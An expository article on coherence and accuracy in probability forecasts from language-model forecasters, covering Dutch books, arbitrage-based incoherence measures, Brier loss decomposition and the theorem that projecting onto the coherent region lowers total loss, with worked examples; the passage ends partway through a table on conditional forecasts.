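# Coherence and accuracy in probability forecasts made by AI systems

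## What do coherence and accuracy mean for a set of forecasts?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is. Weather services, bookmakers and intelligence analysts have long made such forecasts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now make them too, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasting systems built on these models can compete with expert human forecasters. There are two ways to test such forecasts. A test of accuracy compares them with what happened. A test of coherence checks whether forecasts on several related questions fit together under the laws of probability. The coherence test is appealing mainly because it doesn't require waiting for the events, which raises the question of how much people can learn about accuracy from a coherence result.

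Suppose someone asks a language model how likely the Democratic Party is to win a US presidential election, and the model answers 60%. Asked about the Republican Party in a separate session, with no record of the first, it again answers 60%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) opens with this example. Either answer alone is reasonable for a close race, but they cannot both be right, because at most one party can win and the two probabilities add up to 120%.

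### Why separate questions get clashing answers

This can happen without an arithmetic mistake in either session. A typical forecasting system answers each question separately. It searches the web, reasons over the results, and returns a number without comparing it with its answers to other questions. Yuan and colleagues describe a system that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These probabilities can't both be right, since every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. They suggest this could happen if the system reasoned mainly about nomination procedures and coalition management inside the party for one answer, and about the economy and the polls for the other.

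Dividing the work among several components produces the same effect. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) asked each of four specialist components how likely a different sector was to produce the largest US AI startup IPO of 2026. The sectors were infrastructure, model labs, applications and everything else. No component had information showing that the four sectors covered every possibility, and their probabilities summed to 2.50.

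People also give incoherent answers, but a person filling in a form can look back at earlier answers. A language model usually can't, because users mostly send their questions in sessions that share no context. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) deliberately reproduced this situation in the main experiment of *Dutch Books for Language Models* by asking each question in a separate session.

### Events, atoms and the coherent region

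Some vocabulary makes the idea of "fitting together" exact. A *forecast set* is the list of probabilities that one forecaster gives to a group of related questions. Each question asks about an *event*, and the *atoms* are the finest outcomes that the questions can tell apart. Exactly one atom comes true. The two election questions have three atoms, and a small table records which atom makes which event true:

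| Event | Democrat wins | Republican wins | Someone else wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Democrats win | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The Republicans win | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A forecast set is *coherent* if a single probability distribution over the atoms could have produced it. In practice this means finding a weight for every atom, none of them negative and all of them together summing to 1, so that each forecast equals the total weight of the atoms that make its event true. For the answers 60% and 60% the first two weights would have to be 0.6 each. The third would then have to be −0.2, so no such distribution exists. (Several papers write "consistent" where this vocabulary has "coherent".)

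We can also show coherence on a graph, with the Democratic forecast along one axis and the Republican forecast along the other. Each column of the table becomes a point, (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), which is the forecast set of somebody who already knew the result. The coherent forecast sets are the weighted averages of these points, so they fill the triangle between them, and (0.6, 0.6) lies outside it. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, credit the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti with the general result that the *coherent region* is always the convex hull of the possible outcomes, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

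The shape of the coherent region depends on how the questions are logically related. If nobody outside the two parties can win, the third column of the table disappears and the Republican question becomes the negation of the Democratic one. The triangle shrinks to a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), on which the two forecasts sum to exactly 1, so changing one forecast without an equal and opposite change to the other makes the pair incoherent.

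A nested pair, such as winning by at least 1% and winning by at least 5%, leaves much more room for coherent forecasts. With the 1% question on the first axis, the coherent region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which fills half of the unit square. Someone who picked both numbers uniformly at random would therefore pass this check half the time. The pair from Yuan and colleagues, (0.40, 0.50), lies just above the diagonal, outside the triangle.

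For a three-way partition, where exactly one of three candidates must win, the three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a cube. The coherent forecasts form a flat triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which contains the triples of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A model's actual answers can fall outside this triangle. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) cites an audit of a commercial decision model that returned probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels, one label at a time, with an average sum of 1.14.

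Checking relations pair by pair can miss an incoherence. If three rival candidates each get a probability of 0.4, any two add up to an acceptable 0.8, but all three add up to 1.2, which exceeds the maximum of 1. Paleka and colleagues test ten logical patterns separately. In the pattern for conjunctions, for example, if A has probability 0.7 and B has 0.8, the probability of both must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. A table of atoms covers every such constraint among the listed events at once. It does not directly cover patterns with conditional probabilities, which need their own checks because they multiply forecasts. For example, the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both.

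### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

The two 60% forecasts also cause trouble when the forecaster bets on them. Each forecast can be treated as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. If the forecaster will buy or sell at that price, a bettor can sell it both election bets at 0.60 each.

| Outcome | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Bettor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat wins | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
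| Republican wins | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Someone else wins | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

The bettor gains at least 0.20 whoever wins. A *Dutch book* is a collection of bets like this one, priced at the forecaster's own probabilities, that is certain to lose the forecaster money. De Finetti's theorem connects Dutch books to the geometry by showing that a set of forecasts is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it.

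According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea behind the theorem in passing in "Truth and Probability", and Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that coherent prices are safe from a sure loss. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) follows the common practice of crediting the whole equivalence to de Finetti, whose classic statement of it is in *La prévision* (1937).

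If a forecast set is coherent, some distribution over the atoms matches every price, and each bet has an average payoff of zero under that distribution. Any combination of the bets then also averages zero, so it cannot win on every atom. If the forecast set is incoherent, it is a point outside the coherent region. Because the region has no dents, a straight boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can separate the point from the whole region. The direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the stakes for a combination that wins on every atom. For (0.6, 0.6), the boundary runs parallel to the line where the forecasts sum to 1, so the perpendicular direction puts equal stakes on both parties, as in the table's bet.

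Philosophers have long argued over whether a Dutch book proves anything about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article sets out several objections, including that an incoherent agent can refuse to bet and that a bettor who takes the wrong side of every bet would give that agent a sure gain. These objections matter much less when nobody is betting. Andrews and Sarkar use the guaranteed profit to measure incoherence, not to predict financial loss. They also leave open whether the probabilities a model states match any belief it has.

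Another objection in the article does apply here. Someone with no idea whether a statement is a logical truth may reasonably give it a probability of 0.5, which is incoherent under the theorem. A forecaster can fail a coherence check simply because the logical link between two questions was hard to see.

### Measuring the size of an incoherence

Coherence as defined so far is all or nothing, and 60% with 41% fails as surely as 60% with 60%. To grade the failure, Andrews and Sarkar compute the *arbitrage profit*, the largest gain that a bettor could guarantee for each unit of total stake. Write *p*ᵢ for the stated probability of event *i*, *M*ᵢⱼ for the table entry (1 if atom *j* makes event *i* true, otherwise 0), and *b*ᵢ for the stake on event *i*, negative when the bettor sells. The arbitrage profit is

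$$\ell_\infty(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{j}\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's net gain if atom *j* comes true. The minimum over atoms gives the bettor's worst case, and the maximum over stakes makes that worst case as good as possible. Without the cap on total stakes, a bettor with a guaranteed profit could increase it without limit by scaling up every bet. This is a *linear program* that maximises a number *t*, subject to the requirement that the gain on every atom be at least *t* and the total stake at most 1. Standard software solves such problems quickly. In the two-party example, the best plan stakes half a unit on each sale, and the arbitrage profit is 0.10.

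The arbitrage profit is also the distance from the forecast set to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest difference between a stated probability and its coherent replacement. If the profit is 0.10, changing each probability by at most 0.10 is enough to make the forecasts coherent, and no smaller limit would work. For example, moving both parties from 0.6 to 0.5 makes the forecasts coherent.

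Andrews and Sarkar prove the equality by letting the bettor's opponent choose any distribution over atoms instead of a single worst atom. This doesn't change the bettor's worst-case gain, because an average of gains is never below the smallest one. A minimax theorem then allows the opponent to choose first. Once the distribution is fixed, the bettor does best by putting the entire stake on the event with the largest gap, so the opponent picks the distribution that minimizes the largest gap.

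Their worked example uses a model's forecasts of *z*, a stock's next-day return divided by the standard deviation of its previous 60 daily returns. The model gave probability 0.4000 to *z* being between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to *z* being between 0 and 1. These sum to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to *z* being between −1 and 1. A bettor could buy a third of a unit of each part and sell a third of a unit of the whole. The payouts would cancel whatever the value of *z*, and the bettor would keep a third of the 0.0334 difference, or 0.01113. Raising both parts by 0.01113 and lowering the whole by the same amount would restore coherence. The profit is far too large to come from rounding, because the model reported four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can create a profit of at most 0.00005.

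The arbitrage profit depends on the list of questions. Adding questions can raise it but never lower it, so a low figure on a short list of loosely related events shows little. Incoherence can also be measured in other ways. Kotawala uses straight-line distance, which puts the pair (0.6, 0.6) about 0.14 from the region. Paleka and colleagues imagine a market whose prices respond logarithmically, so that errors near 0 and 1 count for more. For example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs have an arbitrage profit of 0.05, but the logarithmic measure is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Someone who thinks a wrong forecast of 1% is worse than a wrong forecast of 50% will prefer the logarithmic measure.

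### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

The standard measure of accuracy is the *Brier loss*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower losses are better. Predd and colleagues use the example of forecasts of 0.6 for an event E and 0.9 for an event F that happens whenever E does. If F happens and E does not, the losses are 0.01 for F and 0.36 for E, a total of 0.37 and an average of 0.185. Proofs about coherence use the total and reports of experiments usually give the average, but both rank forecasters in the same order on a fixed list of questions. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question has an average loss of 0.25.

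Squaring the difference may look arbitrary, and the obvious alternative is the plain difference. The reason for squaring lies in what each rule rewards. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and announces *x*. The expected Brier loss is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2 = p(1-p)+(x-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when *x* equals *p*. A loss with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Predd and colleagues put numbers on it: someone who believes 0.6 expects a loss of 0.24 from saying 0.6 and 0.2425 from saying 0.65. Under the plain difference, the honest answer has an expected loss of 0.48 and the exaggerated one only 0.47. Saying 1 would bring it down to 0.40, so that rule pays forecasters to overstate. The Brier loss is not the only proper rule. Another is the logarithmic score, which charges minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened,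 and which has no upper limit for a confident mistake.

The equation also works if *p* is the *true probability* of the event rather than someone's belief. The expected loss is then *p*(1 − *p*), which no forecaster can remove, plus the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. As Yuan and colleagues point out, nobody observes true probabilities, only whether the event happened. Over many questions, however, a similar split is possible using observed frequencies instead.

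### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster might give ten events a probability of 0.8 and another ten a probability of 0.2. If six of the first ten and two of the second ten happen, the forecaster's average Brier loss is 0.22. This loss has three parts.

*Irreducible uncertainty* depends only on the questions. Eight of the 20 events happened, so the base rate is 0.4 and the irreducible uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Someone who knew only the base rate and answered 0.4 every time would have this loss.

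*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% should happen. This forecaster's 0.2 answers are perfectly calibrated, but only 60% of the events given 0.8 happened, a squared gap of 0.04. The 0.8 answers are half of the total, so their miscalibration adds 0.02 to the average loss.

*Discrimination* is how far the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. In the higher group 60% happened and in the lower group 20%, each 0.2 away from the base rate of 40%. The average squared distance is 0.04, and it counts in the forecaster's favour. The sum is

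$$\text{Brier loss}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{discrimination}+\text{calibration error}=0.24-0.04+0.02=0.22.$$

The split is usually credited to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who called discrimination "resolution". Forecasting platforms use "resolution" to mean settling a question, so "discrimination" is less likely to confuse readers. The equation is exact when all the forecasts in a group are the same number. When analysts group nearby forecasts, such as those from 0.75 to 0.85, the two sides differ slightly.

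Splitting the loss is useful because its parts can change separately. The person who answers 0.4 to all 20 questions has no calibration error and no discrimination, and has a worse loss (0.24) than the overconfident forecaster (0.22). If the overconfident forecaster learned to say 0.6 instead of 0.8, the loss would fall to 0.20 with no new knowledge about any event. The name "irreducible" is slightly misleading, because although no forecaster can change that term, perfect discrimination would cancel it and bring the loss to zero. Since the term depends on the questions, Brier losses from different lists are not directly comparable. For rare events with a base rate of 0.1, the term is 0.09 rather than 0.24.

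### What each test needs

To compute an arbitrage profit, an examiner needs the forecasts and a correct table of atoms. Kato warns that a wrong logical relation makes the test refute the wrong thing. Such mistakes are easy to make with real questions, because two wordings that look like opposites can have settlement rules that leave some outcomes covered by neither. Paleka and colleagues therefore have a language model check each generated group of questions and reject any group that lacks the intended relation. Yuan and colleagues use a similar filter, and they found no errors when they read 150 of the approved groups by hand.

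Measuring accuracy with Brier loss takes many outcomes, because a single event failing to happen does not show that a 70% forecast was wrong. Outcomes can arrive weeks after the forecast or, as Kato notes, never. Old questions with known answers are a partial substitute, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the answers may already be in the model's training data, and that some kinds of question, such as those about pandemics before 2020, have no suitable record to draw on. Coherence can be checked before outcomes are known, and they built a set of 3,000 coherence checks on questions that settle in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probabilities of a stock's return on a single trading day two, five and ten years after dates in late 2025. The arbitrage profit on the ten-year forecasts averaged 0.0077 per unit staked, but their Brier loss cannot be calculated until 2035.

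## Why does making incoherent forecasts coherent lower their total Brier loss, and when does that guarantee lapse?

The *projection* of an incoherent forecast set is the point of the coherent region nearest to the original forecasts. Even before any question settles, we know that the projection *dominates* the original set, meaning that the projection's total Brier loss will be lower in every possible outcome.

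De Finetti studied this guarantee for the Brier loss, and later authors extended it to other scoring rules. It applies only to the total loss over all the related questions, and a real forecasting test can fail to meet its conditions.

### The proof

The total Brier loss of a forecast set *p* in an outcome *v*, which is a list of 1s and 0s, is the sum of the squared differences (*p*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)². By Pythagoras's theorem, this is the squared straight-line distance from *p* to *v*, so lowering the loss in every outcome means getting closer to every corner of the coherent region. Moving an incoherent *p* to its projection *q* does this, just as a person outside a fenced field gets closer to every fence post by walking to the nearest point of the fence, provided the fence has no inward bends. Someone already inside the field can't get closer to every post, because every step takes them further from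 at least one.

The proof depends on the angle at *q* between the directions to *p* and *v*, which must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, the straight path from *q* to *v* would begin by moving closer to *p*. That path stays inside the coherent region, because the region is convex and contains both *q* and *v*. Some point of the region would therefore be closer to *p* than *q* is, but *q* was chosen as the nearest point.

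The same step in symbols uses the dot product, which is positive when two directions make an angle of less than 90 degrees. A point that lies a fraction *t* of the way from *q* to *v* has a squared distance from *p* of

$$\|p-q\|^2-2t\,(p-q)\cdot(v-q)+t^2\|v-q\|^2.$$

If the dot product were positive, the middle term would outweigh the last one for small enough *t*, and the point would be closer to *p* than *q* is. So the dot product is zero or negative. Expanding the squared distance from *p* to *v* then gives

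$$\|p-v\|^2=\|p-q\|^2+\|q-v\|^2-2(p-q)\cdot(v-q)\;\ge\;\|p-q\|^2+\|q-v\|^2.$$

The left side is the total loss of the original forecasts, and ‖*q* − *v*‖² is the total loss of the projection. Projecting therefore lowers the total loss by at least ‖*p* − *q*‖², the squared distance between the original forecasts and the projection. This holds for every outcome *v*, regardless of which outcomes are likely or how good the forecaster is.

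The inequality also produces a Dutch book. A bettor who stakes *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ on each event is guaranteed to gain at least the same squared distance. For two rival parties at 0.6 each, the projection is (0.5, 0.5), so the bettor sells 0.1 of each bet and gains at least 0.02, an arbitrage profit of 0.10 per unit staked.

The proof works for any point *v* in the coherent region, not just the corners. The true probabilities are such a point as long as the questions actually have the assumed logical relations. As Kotawala notes, projection therefore also reduces the total squared error against the true probabilities, again by at least the squared distance moved.

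### Two incoherent pairs

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. Coherent pairs lie on the line segment where the two forecasts sum to 1, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). If the event happens, the original pair has a total loss of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while the coherent pair has a total loss of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The totals are the same if the event doesn't happen. Each forecast moved by 0.1, so the squared distance between the pairs is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. This equals the improvement exactly because the line from the original pair to (0.5, 0.5) meets the segment at a right angle.

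The nested pair from Yuan and colleagues is more interesting, with 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.50 for a win by at least 5%. The nearest point in the coherent triangle is (0.45, 0.45). Two simpler repairs would copy one forecast over the other, giving (0.50, 0.50) or (0.40, 0.40). The total losses are:

| Outcome | Original (0.40, 0.50) | Projection (0.45, 0.45) | Copy the 5% forecast (0.50, 0.50) | Copy the 1% forecast (0.40, 0.40) |
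|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not win by 1% | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.720 |

Projection lowers the loss by 0.005, 0.105 and 0.005. The guaranteed minimum reduction is the squared distance moved, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The reduction equals this minimum in the top and bottom rows because those outcomes are the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lie on the edge that the forecasts were moved to. The corner for a narrow win, (1, 0), is not on that edge. The angle at the projected point between the original forecasts and this corner is about 174 degrees, so projection moves the forecasts almost straight towards the corner and lowers the loss by much more.

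Both copying repairs also produce coherent forecasts, but neither dominates the original. Copying the forecast for winning by 5% raises the total loss if the candidate doesn't win by 1%, and copying the forecast for winning by 1% raises it if the candidate wins by 5%. So removing an incoherence doesn't always lower the loss. Only the projection and some other coherent sets of forecasts near it are guaranteed to do so.

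More than one coherent set usually dominates an incoherent set of forecasts. Predd and colleagues give the example of forecasts of 0.95 for an event E and 0.55 for an event F that must happen whenever E does. The coherent pair (0.6, 0.9) dominates these forecasts, and so does their projection, (0.75, 0.75). Neither of these pairs dominates the other, because (0.6, 0.9) has the lower loss if F happens without E and (0.75, 0.75) has the lower loss otherwise. Logic alone is enough to show that a dominating set exists, but choosing among them requires knowing something about E and F.

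The guaranteed reduction in loss can be large when there are more questions. In Kotawala's IPO example, the four specialist components' forecasts were 0.749 from the coherent region, so projecting them onto it would lower the total loss by at least 0.56 whichever sector won. For a partition like this one, projection subtracts an equal share of the excess from every forecast, unless that would push one of them below zero. Because the guaranteed reduction is the square of the distance, it shrinks quickly as the incoherence gets smaller. For an event and its negation forecast at 0.51 each, it is only 0.0002.

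### Other proper scoring rules

The theorem of Predd and colleagues covers any finite list of events and any scoring rule that is continuous and strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report has the lowest expected loss. The theorem has two halves:

- If a forecast set is incoherent, some coherent forecast set has a lower total loss in every outcome.
- If a forecast set is coherent, every different forecast set has a higher total loss in at least one outcome.

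Because the Brier score is proper, no other set of forecasts can do at least as well as a coherent set *p* on every atom. Some distribution over the atoms produces *p*. Under that distribution, the expected total Brier loss of a different set *r* exceeds that of *p* by exactly ‖*r* − *p*‖². This excess is positive, so *r* must have a higher loss than *p* on at least one atom. Changing coherent forecasts is therefore a gamble, and whether it is a good one depends on evidence about the events.

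For incoherent forecasts, the proof needs a distance that fits the scoring rule. Write *s*(1, *x*) for the loss of a forecast *x* when the event happens and *s*(0, *x*) for its loss when the event doesn't. Predd and colleagues define

$$\varphi(x)=-x\,s(1,x)-(1-x)\,s(0,x),$$

which is minus the expected loss of a forecaster who believes *x* and reports *x*. For a strictly proper rule, the graph of φ always curves upwards, so it lies above each of its tangent lines. The *Bregman divergence* from *x* to *y* is the height of the graph at *y* above the tangent drawn at *x*. Added up over the questions, it is

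$$d(y,x)=\sum_i\big[\varphi(y_i)-\varphi(x_i)-\varphi'(x_i)(y_i-x_i)\big].$$

With the Brier loss, φ(*x*) is *x*² − *x* and the divergence works out as the squared distance. With the logarithmic score, it is the relative entropy used in information theory. The total loss of *p* in outcome *v* is always *d*(*v*, *p*) plus an amount that doesn't depend on the forecasts. Predd and colleagues choose *q* as the coherent set with the smallest *d*(*q*, *p*), and repeat the argument about the start of the path from *q* to *v*. It yields

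$$d(v,q)\le d(v,p)-d(q,p),$$

so the total loss falls by at least *d*(*q*, *p*) in every outcome. The order of the two arguments matters, because most Bregman divergences change when they are swapped.

The logarithmic score needs extra care because its loss can be infinite, and the difference between two infinite losses is undefined. Predd and colleagues first improve the forecasts on the outcomes where the loss is finite. They then blend in a small share of the other outcomes, which makes the loss finite there too without undoing the improvement.

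The theorem of Predd and colleagues assumes that the total loss is a sum over the questions and that the scoring rule is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. Richard Pettigrew announced a proof without the first assumption, but it had flaws. Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss then found correct proofs, and *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021) sets out the result for any continuous, strictly proper rule. This did not settle whether the result holds for rules with jumps, a question Predd and colleagues had listed as open.

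Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with the weakest condition that still gives domination. With two possible outcomes, each coherent forecast can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its scores in the two outcomes, where Pruss counts higher scores as better. In his counterexample, a jump in the scoring rule splits these points into two arcs, with a gap between them on the side of the plot where both scores are high. Every point on the arcs has a score of at most about 0.71 in one of the outcomes. The rule could give an incoherent forecast a score of 1.2 in both outcomes and remain proper, and no coherent forecast would dominate it.

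Rules with finite scores guarantee domination exactly when the coherent scores have no gap of this kind. A rule with jumps can meet this condition, as does one of Pruss's examples, which adds a penalty for giving probability zero to what actually happens. Tests of AI forecasters mostly use the Brier loss or the logarithmic score, both continuous, so the extension to rules with jumps matters more to the philosophical argument that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

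### Individual forecasts can get worse

The guarantee covers the total loss over all the related questions. In the example with 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, projection always makes one of the two forecasts worse. If the event happens, the loss on the event rises from 0.16 to 0.25 while the loss on the negation falls from 0.36 to 0.25.

Yuan and colleagues object that whether projection improves forecasts depends entirely on the true probabilities. In their election example, if the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, moving both forecasts to 0.45 brings each closer to the truth. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the 1% forecast was exactly right, and projection makes it less accurate.

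That is correct for each forecast alone but not for the pair. With true probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, the squared error of the 1% forecast rises from 0 to 0.0025, but that of the 5% forecast falls from 0.04 to 0.0225, so the total falls from 0.040 to 0.025. With true probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, the total falls from 0.020 to 0.005, again by 0.015. In general, the expected improvement is 0.005 plus a tenth of the gap between the two true probabilities. The gap is never negative, because a win by 5% can't be more likely than a win by 1%.

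By the same arithmetic, raising the 1% forecast from 0.40 to 0.45 increases its expected loss if the event's true probability is below 0.425. Lowering the 5% forecast from 0.50 to 0.45 increases its expected loss if that event's true probability is above 0.475. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one forecast always improves in expectation. Projection cannot identify the worse forecast and correct only that one. It splits the correction equally because it uses only the numbers, whereas Yuan and colleagues want to use the reasoning behind each forecast as well.

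The difference between total loss and loss on individual questions becomes serious when a test scores only some of the questions. Yuan and colleagues generate related questions around one from a forecasting benchmark, but calculate the Brier loss on the original question alone, because most of the generated ones have no recorded outcome. Suppose the 1% question is the original and its true probability is 0.40. Projection raises its expected loss from 0.2400 to 0.2425, and the test score leaves out the larger improvement on the 5% question.

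A generated question can worsen the original forecast much more than this. If a system correctly gives 0.80 to an event and then carelessly gives 0.60 to its negation, projection changes the forecasts to 0.60 and 0.40. The expected Brier loss on the original question rises by 0.04, from 0.16 to 0.20. Projection still lowered the average loss on the original questions by 2.79% in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, although the theorem does not guarantee a reduction on those questions alone.

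Predd and colleagues allow a different scoring rule for each question, so their theorem can cover an unscored question by giving it a loss of zero. But it then no longer guarantees a lower total loss, because a loss that is always zero isn't strictly proper: every forecast gets the same score. For such rules, they prove only that some coherent set of forecasts does at least as well as the original in every outcome. For example, when only the 1% question is scored, keeping its forecast at 0.40 and lowering the 5% forecast to 0.40 makes the set coherent but leaves the score unchanged.

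### False relations and wrong labels

The proof requires the recorded outcome to lie in the coherent region, and it may not if someone has misunderstood how the questions are related. Suppose two candidates each have a true probability of 0.4 of winning an election, a third has the remaining 0.2, and a system forecasts 0.4 for each of the first two. These forecasts are coherent and exactly right. An examiner who has forgotten the third candidate will think the two forecasts should sum to 1 and will raise both to 0.5. If the third candidate wins, this change raises the total loss from 0.32 to 0.50. The expected total loss rises from 0.48 to 0.50.

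According to Kotawala, projecting forecasts onto the assumed coherent region lowers their expected total Brier loss by the squared distance from the original forecasts to the true probabilities, minus the squared distance from the projected forecasts to the true probabilities. If the true probabilities lie inside that region, the expected loss falls by at least the squared distance between the original and projected forecasts. If they lie outside it, the expected loss can rise.

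Leaving out a doubtful relation is safer than asserting it, because asserting a false relation cuts possible outcomes out of the region and voids the guarantee. Overlooking a true relation only makes the region larger. The outcome is still inside it, so projection still can't raise the total loss, though it may miss an improvement. For example, an examiner who didn't notice that a 5% win is also a 1% win would leave forecasts of 0.40 for a 1% win and 0.50 for a 5% win unchanged.

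Recorded outcomes can also violate a valid logical relation. If a question about A settles as "yes", then a question about "A or B" must do the same, but people write and settle these questions separately and sometimes make mistakes. In Kotawala's data, projection lowered the average Brier loss for three kinds of logical relation, but for "or" questions the loss rose by 0.0027 (p = 0.07). He suspects that a small share of wrong labels caused the rise.

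Chance cannot explain the rise in loss, despite the p-value of 0.07, because the guarantee holds in every outcome and not only on average. If Kotawala had scored every question in each group against labels that obeyed the relation, the loss could not have risen in even one group, apart from rounding. At least one of those conditions must therefore have failed. Wrong labels or groups with a missing answer would explain the rise. Anyone running such a test can treat a higher total loss after projection as a sign of a mistake in the relations, the labels or the scoring.

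### Matching the distance to the score

Projecting incoherent forecasts onto the nearest coherent ones is guaranteed to lower the loss only when the distance used in the projection matches the scoring rule. Suppose a test weights the squared error on an event three times as heavily as the error on its negation, and a model gives both a probability of 0.6. Ordinary projection, which weights the two errors equally, changes the forecasts to (0.5, 0.5). If the event happens, the weighted loss rises from 0.84 to 1.00. A projection that uses the test's weights changes the forecasts to (0.55, 0.45) instead, which lowers the weighted loss by 0.03 whether or not the event happens.

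With the logarithmic score, the mismatch can be infinitely bad. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win, and a system gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.05. Ordinary projection would subtract an equal amount from each, but C has too little to give up, so the result is (0.55, 0.45, 0). This lowers the total Brier loss whoever wins. The projection that matches the logarithmic score instead lowers the log-odds of all three candidates by the same amount, which gives about (0.542, 0.432, 0.026). The table shows the total logarithmic loss of each set:

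| Winner | Original (0.70, 0.60, 0.05) | Ordinary projection (0.55, 0.45, 0) | Matching projection (0.542, 0.432, 0.026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| B | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| C | 5.12 | infinite | 5.00 |

The matching projection lowers the logarithmic loss by about 0.12 in every case. Here it also happens to lower the total Brier loss whoever wins, so someone who didn't know which of the two scores a test would use could safely choose it.

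In general, one projection can't be guaranteed to improve forecasts under several divergences at once. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, studied a similar problem in which "coherent" means that a language model gives the same answers to equivalent prompts. They prove that projecting the model onto the coherent set improves it when the same Bregman divergence measures both the projection and the improvement. They also show that choosing the coherent model that minimizes the largest of several divergences doesn't guarantee an improvement. Their impossibility results suggest that one projection could improve all the divergences at once only under very restrictive assumptions.

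The arbitrage profit needs similar caution because it counts only the largest single change, and a coherent set that is nearest by that measure may not dominate the original. Take forecasts of 0.6 each for an event and its negation, and 0.3 for an unrelated event. Both (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) are 0.1 away by this measure. If the unrelated event doesn't happen, the second set has a higher total Brier loss than the original, because its loss rises by 0.07 on that event and falls by only 0.02 on the other two forecasts. The arbitrage profit does give a minimum for the improvement from ordinary projection. The straight-line distance between two forecast sets is never less than the largest single change, so an arbitrage profit of 0.10 means that ordinary projection will lower the total Brier loss by at least 0.10², or 0.01.

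### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters also answer conditional questions such as "If the bill comes to a vote, will it pass?" For these forecasts to be coherent, the chance of a vote times the chance of passing given a vote must equal the chance of both. This product rule breaks the proof, which requires the set of coherent forecasts to be convex, meaning that every point on the line between two coherent forecasts is also coherent. With the three chances listed in that order, the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0.16) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.16) both obey the rule, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.16), does not, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25.

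Conditional forecasts must also be scored differently, because if a bill never comes to a vote, there is no way to tell whether it would have passed. De Finetti scored a conditional forecast only when its condition came true, which preserves the link between coherence and domination. According to *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014), he proved that a finite set of conditional forecasts is safe from a sure betting loss exactly when no rival set dominates it under the Brier loss, and that the product rule is necessary for this.

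Later work covers other scores. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane) gives conditions under which a strictly proper rule can replace the Brier loss for forecasts of events. *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2011) extends the theorem for unconditional events, proving that conditional probabilities are coherent exactly when they are undominated, for any strictly proper rule that is continuous and bounded. *Coherent conditional previsions and proper scoring rules* (Biazzo, Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2012) extends this result to conditional forecasts of numerical quantities. These last two results don't cover the logarithmic score, because it is unbounded.

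These theorems establish that a dominating set exists, but ordinary projection may not find it. Suppose a system gives a bill a 0.5 chance of coming to a vote, a 0.6 chance of passing if it does, and a 0.4 chance of coming to a vote and passing. The product rule requires the last figure to be 0.3. The table compares the total Brier loss of these forecasts with that of two coherent alternatives, rounded to three decimal places:

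| Outcome | Original (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) | A dominating set (0.532, 0.653, 0.347) | Nearest by ordinary distance (0.538, 0.632, 0.340) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 0.410 | 0.403 | 0.405 |
| Vote, bill fails | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.728 |
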